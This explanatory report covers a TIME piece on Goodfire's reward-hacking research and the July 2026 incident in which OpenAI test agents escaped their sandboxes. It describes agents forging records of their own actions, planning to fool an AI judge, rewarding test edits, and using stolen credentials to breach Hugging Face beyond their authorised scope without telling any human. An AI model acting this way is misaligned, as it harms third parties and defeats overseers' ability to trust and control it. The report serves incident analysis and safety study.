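# The AI incidents TIME cited when it reported Goodfire's November 2026 study of cheating

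## What TIME reported and which incidents it meant

On 5 November 2026, TIME published Booth's *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (2026), about a new method for training AI models to cheat less. Researchers at Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies how AI models work internally, developed the method and shared their study with TIME before publishing it. Booth cited three real-world cases to show why cheating matters: while maximizing test scores, AI models had hacked a multibillion-dollar company, meddled with government data and sent police a made-up tip about a homicide.

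All three cases involve agents, which are AI models that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and act over many steps without a person approving each one. Developers and outside bodies test a model's abilities or behaviour by running evaluations. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent's test score usually comes from a benchmark.

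Booth explains all three cases by saying that the models were after points. This is a strong claim, because an agent can do something harmful during a test for reasons that have little to do with the score, and the evidence about motive differs from case to case.

### Which events fit the descriptions

Matching Booth's short descriptions to documented events takes some inference, but the police tip is almost certainly the false one about unsolved murders that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed the episode that October. It is so strange for an AI model to send police invented murder evidence that a second case would probably have made the news too.

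The company is very probably Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Investors valued it at $4.5 billion in August 2023, so its size fits. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach or change.

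Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) had already used this break-in, which involved hundreds of OpenAI agents, as its opening example of cheating. (Hundreds of agents is consistent with two models, since a developer can run many agents on one model at the same time.) By Goodfire's account, the agents were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, not for money or intellectual property. A journalist writing about the company's next study on cheating would have had this example readily available.

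TIME may instead have meant the incidents Anthropic announced at the end of July, in which its models hacked into three real companies during tests of their hacking skills. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic put this down to a misunderstanding with an outside company, which had set up the sandboxes and mistakenly given the models internet access. The models had instructions to attack fictional targets, but one broke into a real company with the same name as its target and took several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems.

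Anthropic did not name the three companies, so one of them could be worth billions, but Booth would have needed to know which one to say so. The Claude models also did roughly what the test asked, but to the wrong companies, which makes them a poor example for an article about cheating. The Hugging Face incident fits the article much better.

The reference to government data is the hardest of the three to match to an incident. Booth most likely meant OpenAI's agents, which acted on US federal websites while looking for answers. The other possibility is a case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website. The OpenAI episode fits Booth's explanation better, because an agent looking for answers is at least plausibly trying to get a better score. However, submitting a form adds to an agency's records, and a journalist could fairly call that meddling with data.

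### How a test score can reward cheating

The usual explanation for why a score would lead an agent to break rules starts with how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring to get a high score without solving the task as its developers intended. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the standard name for this, reward hacking, in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

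Suppose the task is to repair a small program that computes the median of a list of numbers but gives wrong answers for lists of even length. Ten automated tests each run the program on one list and compare the result with a stored correct answer. Three of the lists have an even length, so three tests fail. An attempt earns 1 point if all ten tests pass at the end, and 0 otherwise.

The agent has a command line and can change any file in the folder, including the test file. It can find and fix the bug, or it can replace the three stored answers in the test file with whatever the broken program returns. Either way, ten tests pass and the attempt earns its point.

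In an example with invented figures, the model at the start of training repairs the program in 20% of its attempts, edits the tests in 5% and fails in the other 75%. The average score is 0.25. Many forms of reinforcement learning compare each attempt's score with the average. A repair or an edit comes out at 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and a failure at 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. One simple training rule multiplies the probability of each behaviour by *e* raised to the power of that difference, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

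After one round, repairs have risen from 20% to about 38% of attempts and edits from 5% to about 9.5%. Both have nearly doubled because the rule's only input is a number that is the same for each. Over further rounds the failures disappear but the ratio of four repairs to one edit remains, so the model ends up editing the tests in 20% of its attempts, four times as often as when it started.

Harder tasks make this worse. If the model could repair the program in only 1% of its attempts, and still edited the tests in 5%, training by the same rule would end with the model editing the tests in five out of six attempts. Real training is messier, but it still strengthens both the cheat and the honest solution if they earn the same score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper from November, gives almost the same example,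 in which a model that solves the task and a model that reads the tests may obtain the same reward. The paper calls the general problem underspecification, meaning that the training objective does not specify how the model should solve the task.

Hu and colleagues explain how taking points away for detected edits to the test file can backfire. The monitor, which may be a second AI model or just a keyword search, misses some cheats. In the median example, the model could leave the tests alone and write a program that recognises the three difficult lists and returns the stored answers for them. A monitor that looks only for changed test files would miss this, and the attempt would still earn its full point. Training would then strengthen that cheat, so a monitor that works well early in training can end up missing nearly all the cheating.

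Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, and none of this requires a model to have the motive of score-seeking, which means acting to raise the score whether or not the intended task gets done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses an older experiment to illustrate how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Nobody could have told the difference by watching as long as the coin stayed in its usual place.

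The same goes for the edited tests. A model might change the three stored answers to earn the point, or because it has wrongly concluded that they are incorrect, and the edited file looks the same in both cases.

To find out which it was, investigators read the transcript, the stored record of what a model wrote, reasoned and did during a run. The most useful part is often the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If the model wrote there that the grader only checks whether the tests pass, that would suggest score-seeking. But a chain of thought may not show everything that led to an action, so the absence of such a remark would prove little.

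### What Goodfire changed in training

Goodfire works in a field called interpretability, looking beyond a model's written reasoning for evidence in the numbers the model computes internally. Goodfire's *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* describes the company as a research lab and a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. It has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In an earlier project, Goodfire used small detectors on a model's internal numbers to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. This cut hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact,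 by 58% in the model Gemma-3-12B-IT when the detectors ran alongside it.

The paper by Fel and colleagues builds on that project, and it is almost certainly the study Booth reported, since it matches in publisher, date and subject. Their method, Mechanistic Shaping, adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

The violation measures how far the model breaks a rule about some unwanted concept, such as cheating, and λ sets how heavily that counts. The researchers measure the violation with a probe, which takes the numbers from one layer of the model and scores how strongly the concept is present. In reinforcement learning, the method amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward when the probe's score is high. In the median example, a penalty of 1 point would lower an edited test's score from 1 to 0. The average score would then be 0.20, so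 the edit would score below average and training would make edits rarer instead of more common.

That rule concerns what a model expresses, but Fel and colleagues also write rules about what a model relies on. For example, a system that screens job applications may register an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. Under these rules, the penalty depends on how much the model's output changes when the concept changes. The researchers applied both kinds of rule to image models, to medical scans and to language models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the method suppressed reward hacking while maintaining honest performance, and the improvement carried over to another task. In language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, it also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever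 they say.

The worry about monitors applies here too, because a model trained against a probe may change in ways the probe cannot detect. Fel and colleagues found this in one version of the reward hacking experiment, where training could alter the internal numbers that the probe reads as well as the model's choice of actions. Hacking still fell, but the original probe became much worse at detecting it, and the researchers had to fit a new probe to recover the signal. The effect was milder in the sycophancy experiment. The original detector's score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while a refitted detector remained perfect.

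Freezing the detector only partly solves the problem. In an experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues took the probe's readings from a frozen copy of the original model. This kept the probe working better, but with extended training the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which also earned good scores. Other researchers have treated the danger of evasion as a reason to avoid this kind of training. Fel and colleagues argue for measuring that danger closely instead, because in most of their runs a newly fitted probe could still find the concept. They leave open whether this holds for frontier models, the most capable systems developers train.

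## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises and confined them to sandboxes with no direct internet access. Some of the agents got onto the internet anyway, starting on 8 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service.

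On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report on those days, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a long account of their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI paid them nothing beyond free use of its models, but it chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details.

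### The ExploitGym evaluation

The exercises came from the benchmark that Wang, Schiller and colleagues presented in *ExploitGym* (2026). It measures whether an agent can turn a known bug in real software into a working attack. Many bugs only crash a program, and getting from a crash to control of a computer is difficult even for professional security researchers.

In each of the 898 tasks, the agent gets a program's source code, a description of one bug and an input that triggers it. The agent has to use that bug to run its own code on a target computer, with privileges it should not have. It proves it succeeded by submitting a flag, a secret string on the target that only a successful attacker should be able to read. In the benchmark as Wang and colleagues designed it, an AI judge also reads the record of the attempt and rejects any flag the agent got without using the intended bug.

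The tasks are hard. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best, solving 157 of them within a two-hour limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Some tasks probably have no solution, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a bug can lead to an attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators think 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of them, or 22%. Either the creators' estimate is too high, or models have found the flags for some impossible tasks by another route.

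OpenAI ran the benchmark on several models, but nearly all the agents in the attack ran on two. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and about 95% on an unreleased research model. In its first statement on the break-in, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as pre-release and even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, it added that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI had trained the prototype to persist with long tasks and collaborate with other agents, and it did both in July.

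A customer who asks GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a computer normally runs into refusals and filters. For this evaluation, OpenAI reduced the refusals and switched off the filters to find out the most its models could do and choose safeguards accordingly. A model that refuses a task fails it even if it has the skill, so the usual safeguards would have hidden some of the models' ability. Wang and colleagues disabled safeguards in their experiments for the same reason.

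The agents were therefore allowed to attack the target in their own task, but nothing else. Under their instructions, they had to use the bug they had been given, and any other approach would count as a failure.

### When the evaluation began

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July after a short pause, and the earliest of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied in detail began work at about 21:00 UTC that day. OpenAI dates the first events leading to the break-in to 8 July, and the break-in to 11–13 July. Some press accounts say the evaluation started on 14 July, which cannot be right because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by then.

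OpenAI set the period covered by the METR inquiry as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. The difference matters little in practice, because nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read come from 7 July or later. OpenAI chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to Artifactory, the system through which agents later left their sandboxes.

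Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog, stores software packages. OpenAI ran a copy on its own network so that agents could install the tools they needed without going online, and many agents shared it. The agents had been using it for other purposes since the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

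After agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control in late June, their traffic grew until Artifactory stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy on 6 July, erasing the agents' messages, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The hacking tests resumed the next day.

### Out of the sandbox

The clean copy had weaknesses that OpenAI did not know about. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the first agent in the inquiry started, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet. Agents began trying to fetch task-related material from Hugging Face the same day.

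On the morning of 9 July agents gained a more convenient route by taking control of a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The customer was using Modal to run CyberGym, an older hacking benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agents could now run programs on a machine with full internet access, which they used as a base for much of what followed. They did not break into Modal's own systems.

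OpenAI's figures suggest that agents strayed mainly when they were stuck. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. An agent with a solvable task could finish it and stop, whereas one with an impossible task and a large computing budget had days to look for something else to try.

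### The message board

An agent that later went by the name PHASEONE10841 started the board where most of this discussion took place. It had one of the impossible tasks. Its bug affected only data that the program throws away, so the agent concluded that no attack could exploit the bug. It had noticed traces of other agents' activity in Artifactory, and at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July it left a message there asking for ideas.

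OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, and nobody had authorised them to communicate. Other agents found the message quickly. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. (Some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular.)

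These numbers come from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and caught those agents making mistakes. The message count is probably about right, because it comes from counting entries on the board. It is less certain what particular agents were trying to do.

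Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the flags followed a formula agents could work out from public information. Another agent later confirmed this by comparing a calculated flag with the real one. The agents on the board could then produce the flag for any of their tasks without attacking the target.

The agents could have stopped there, because OpenAI had not switched on the AI judge and a calculated flag would have passed. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected a judge to read their transcripts and reject any flag that did not come from the intended bug. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they thought the judge would spot the flag in the transcript and disqualify the agent. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on the board was aimed at fooling the judge.

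### How the agents divided the work

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent appeared with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it its notes, and the new agent became one of the board's main organisers. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and those agents often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the new agent.

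Most of its assignments were about getting past the judge. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with altered versions that they could break into using the intended bug. They built these versions but, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, never got the evaluation to use them. Others looked for ways to tamper with the grading.

Another group of agents worked on falsifying the record of their own actions, and made more progress. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made the record show a result that its command had not produced. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, although a more thorough forgery would have been harder to notice.

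Some experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that carried them out. The organisers appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Poisoned agents were popular candidates because the others thought they had nothing to lose. Early on, one agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, announced the experiment and never posted again. The others grew worried over the next ten minutes, then warned everyone not to repeat it. Other volunteers arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after their own runs had ended, too late to help themselves.

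The agents also developed rules for sharing files and tools. One agent could own a file or tool, and others could ask it to hold off or could veto a plan. By 13 July some were signing their messages cryptographically, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did.

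At other times agents took the rules seriously. One agent discovered that it could send email from the Modal sandbox, and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, called 38148c, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. An agent with the same name also found the way into Hugging Face.

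### Into Hugging Face's production systems

Hugging Face was a sensible place to look for answers because researchers publish material for AI tests there. Anyone can download many of its datasets, but some are private and others require the owner's approval. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset of records from another AI model's attempts at CyberGym. Since the two benchmarks share many tasks, those records might include working attacks on the same bugs. They might also show how a scorer had judged earlier attempts, which seems to have interested the agents more.

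PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face. At 09:41 UTC on 10 July, 38148c found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset. OpenAI says 14 of them worked. For the rest of the day, agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to restricted datasets, which they got in a few cases.

Until 11 July, the agents had misused other people's accounts but had not entered Hugging Face's own systems. Early that day, 38148c uploaded a dataset that exploited a weakness in how Hugging Face processes uploads. At 04:38 UTC, one of the company's servers returned internal information, including credentials for its production systems. Within half an hour, the credentials were on the message board.

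Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to join the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. At 16:07 UTC, agents first ran a command of their own on a Hugging Face server. Wijk and colleagues credit this to an agent called JAN183411, which became one of the attack's coordinators and assigned other agents to different parts of the intrusion. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several clusters, groups of machines that a company manages together.

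The organiser from 9 July was more ambitious, and sent agents to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the computers that hosted the ExploitGym targets. A connection might have let the agents finally install their altered versions. They found none, and the organiser seems to have dropped the idea.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but do not know what.

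Some of the most serious thefts came after that. On 12 July the remaining agents collected more credentials and downloaded two private CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes. Late that evening they joined Hugging Face's internal network, and by 01:00 UTC on 13 July they had copied some of the company's source code. An agent also altered a private code repository and proposed the change as if it were a routine diagnostic test. This set off an automated test run, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service.

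Hugging Face cut off the agents' access later that day. Some agents still running noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One attributed the error to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait until the service recovered.

Hugging Face recovered a log of about 17,600 actions, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or about four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days on outside computers and about two and a half inside Hugging Face, so the length of the attack depends on whether one counts the time outside. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later corrected its wording on this point. Hugging Face reconstructed the log from records on a sandbox that the agents had used, which makes it a useful check on OpenAI's dates, and it is consistent with them.

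### What the agents took and the harm they did

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and data from private datasets. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.

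The research model's agents did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol mainly built on discoveries already on the board. One repeated the attack on a different Hugging Face server but failed to get further into the system. Another used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. This still shows that a model sold to the public, with its safeguards reduced, could carry out part of a serious intrusion once other agents had found the way in.

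Despite this access, the agents gained little that helped with their tests. They obtained private benchmark files, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that by 13 July the agents had discovered a general way to get past the judge they expected.

The harm to Hugging Face's users also appears to have been limited. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and that it had checked the software it distributes and found it clean. Many developers download models and code from Hugging Face, so an attacker who altered those files could have reached their computers too.

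On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. OpenAI later answered part of that question when it reported that the 731-megabyte file came from a user's private account. Some private data was also public for a time. Agents passed files to one another through public datasets on Hugging Face, and one of them copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. They had encrypted the smaller CyberGym file before uploading it, but they did not protect everything they moved this way.

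Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had compromised and replaced the credentials they had taken. It hired outside forensic specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys that let programs use their accounts.

By OpenAI's count on 28 July, the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They stored data in one account, relayed traffic through another, and only read the contents of the other two. Agents in OpenAI's tests were also attacking OpenAI's own systems. They were still doing so on 19 July, when an alert about that activity prompted the investigation that linked them to Hugging Face.

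## How the Hugging Face break-in was discovered and what investigators concluded

Hugging Face noticed the break-in about a week before OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. The agents took internal information from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on Monday 13 July. OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face told the public about the attack.

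### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security data and separate real threats from daily noise. According to Hugging Face, this system raised the alarm by linking several suspicious signals. The company said it had detected the intrusion earlier in the week of 16 July, but did not say when the first alert came. One of its fixes was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have delayed its response.

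The company then had to reconstruct the attack from the log of the attacker's actions, some of which were decoys. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. (The Chinese company Z.ai makes it, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*.) Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

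The analysis did not identify the attacker. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. The company suggested the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight one without safeguards. In fact, the model's developer had reduced the safeguards for a test.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

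OpenAI had seen signs of this behaviour before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which are open. Staff traced it to agents working on ExploitGym. The agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

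When Artifactory failed a week later, staff found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handle such incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

The response to the June alert is the hardest of these to excuse. The monitoring tool worked, and the people who investigated the alert found the right cause 11 days before the agents got back onto the internet. The mistake was letting the evaluation continue, so better detection would have made little difference.

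### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory accounts. The requests came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. The agents got further while staff investigated, and at 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

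In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside account. Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI realised during this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident. His timeline, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

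The discovery was partly luck. The alert was about an attack on OpenAI, not Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned the rest when it asked one of the victims for help. Hugging Face had OpenAI's network name in its records and might have worked out the answer itself, but there is no sign that it had done so by then.

### From the first statement to the August reports

OpenAI admitted its role in a statement on 21 July. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, but added that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true only of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and presented the break-in as a theft of test solutions.

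Other AI executives pressed for more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. By 28 July Hugging Face had published a technical post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI, and on 29 July OpenAI announced the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. The message board became public a week later in the Black Hat talk.

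The inquiry's report and OpenAI's technical report both appeared on 26 August. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The inquiry described the prompt's main rule, that agents must use only the bug in their task. The full wording could still matter, because OpenAI's tests suggest that instructions strongly affect this behaviour.

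The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

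OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited Wijk and colleagues back twice, in early and mid-August, after they pointed out gaps in their data. For the first two visits, OpenAI picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could easily miss agents that had used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from a simple search for agents that had used the main board. To test how complete the new set was, Wijk and colleagues chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

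They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and studied about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. This hampered their study of motive, because with the model they could have told an agent that no judge would read its transcript and seen whether it still joined the attack.

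GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, using free access worth about $400,000, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. With that much material, misunderstandings could last a long time. Until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, when it was part of an agent's name, usually that of one of the board's main organisers.

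### Answers, or a way past the judge

By the time of the attack, the agents on the board could already calculate their flags but expected an AI judge to reject the flags. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked so that they could fool the judge.

The most direct evidence comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack at around 08:00–09:00 UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. The analysis agents read these transcripts and noted every reason each agent gave for joining.

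| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target computer | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agents also chose a main reason for each agent, which was the grading for about 60% and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two categories overlap. An agent might want a record of another model's attempt because it could contain a working attack or because it could show what the judge accepted. The conclusion that nearly all the agents wanted to know about the grading is therefore safer than the 60–30 split.

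Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411, one of the coordinators, hoped to find hidden records of earlier attempts at its task. It reasoned, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration."

OpenAI's two publications of 26 August explain the agents' motive differently, and the shorter one fits the transcripts better. The technical report keeps to the original account, in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concedes that most agents already had the correct flag and says their beliefs about the judge led them to keep attacking Hugging Face days after finding the flag. The post calls this a "failed metagame" because the agents were reasoning about how to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never switched on. The break-in did not improve their scores.

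Whichever account is right, the agents were trying to pass, so Booth's phrase "maximizing test scores" fits this case fairly well. One agent had come up with the trip-wires, which were scripts that sent the board information about the grading after an agent's run had ended. Shortly before submitting, it considered using its own trip-wire to tamper with the grading as well. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, so it deleted the script.

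The phrase fits less well where agents gave up their own chances to help others. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, agreed to end its run early for a trip-wire experiment that only other agents stood to gain from. It believed it was already "poisoned" and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

There is little sign that the agents were trying to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted with some caution while it worked out what it could do.

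### How many agents objected or stopped

The agents generally knew that Hugging Face was off limits. Wijk and colleagues had 10 to 30 transcripts checked for signs of this. In those transcripts, agents often said that their own or others' actions went beyond the task, and they found none that decided the attack was allowed. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

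Very few agents refused to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one that decided to stay out because it considered the attack malicious. OpenAI quotes two that withdrew, one of which wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Neither source gives the total number of refusals. At most about 50 of the 533 agents already established on the board stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

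Other agents had doubts but carried on. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided that using it that way would be unethical, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions covered only the target. It continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", although the other agent had no authority to give permission.

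None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns with other agents on the message board instead.

### What the agents' reasoning can prove

These passages are good evidence of what the agents knew, because an agent that wrote that its user had authorised only the target server cannot have thought that Hugging Face was part of the exercise. They are weaker evidence of why the agents acted, since a model may leave out some of its reasons or justify a choice it has already made.

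There is some reason to think the agents were candid in their chain of thought. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in changing their chain of thought, where a judge with the full transcript would have seen their plans. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Agents have less reason to disguise their thoughts if they expect nobody to read them.

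In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that discussed falsifying their records wanted to fool the automated judge, not people. Agents also often planned ways around automated security checks, such as disguising a stolen token so that a scanner would miss it. They rarely wrote about deceiving humans, and the examples were weak. In one, an agent chose a stolen account because it looked more established, and so more likely to get a dataset request approved. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their search had missed stronger cases.

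### Limits of the inquiry

The inquiry covered only the dates and questions agreed with OpenAI. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so their work does not confirm it.

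OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company included more than 100. They paraphrased the others, marking the parts whose meaning they were unsure of, so outsiders cannot check the wording of most of the evidence.

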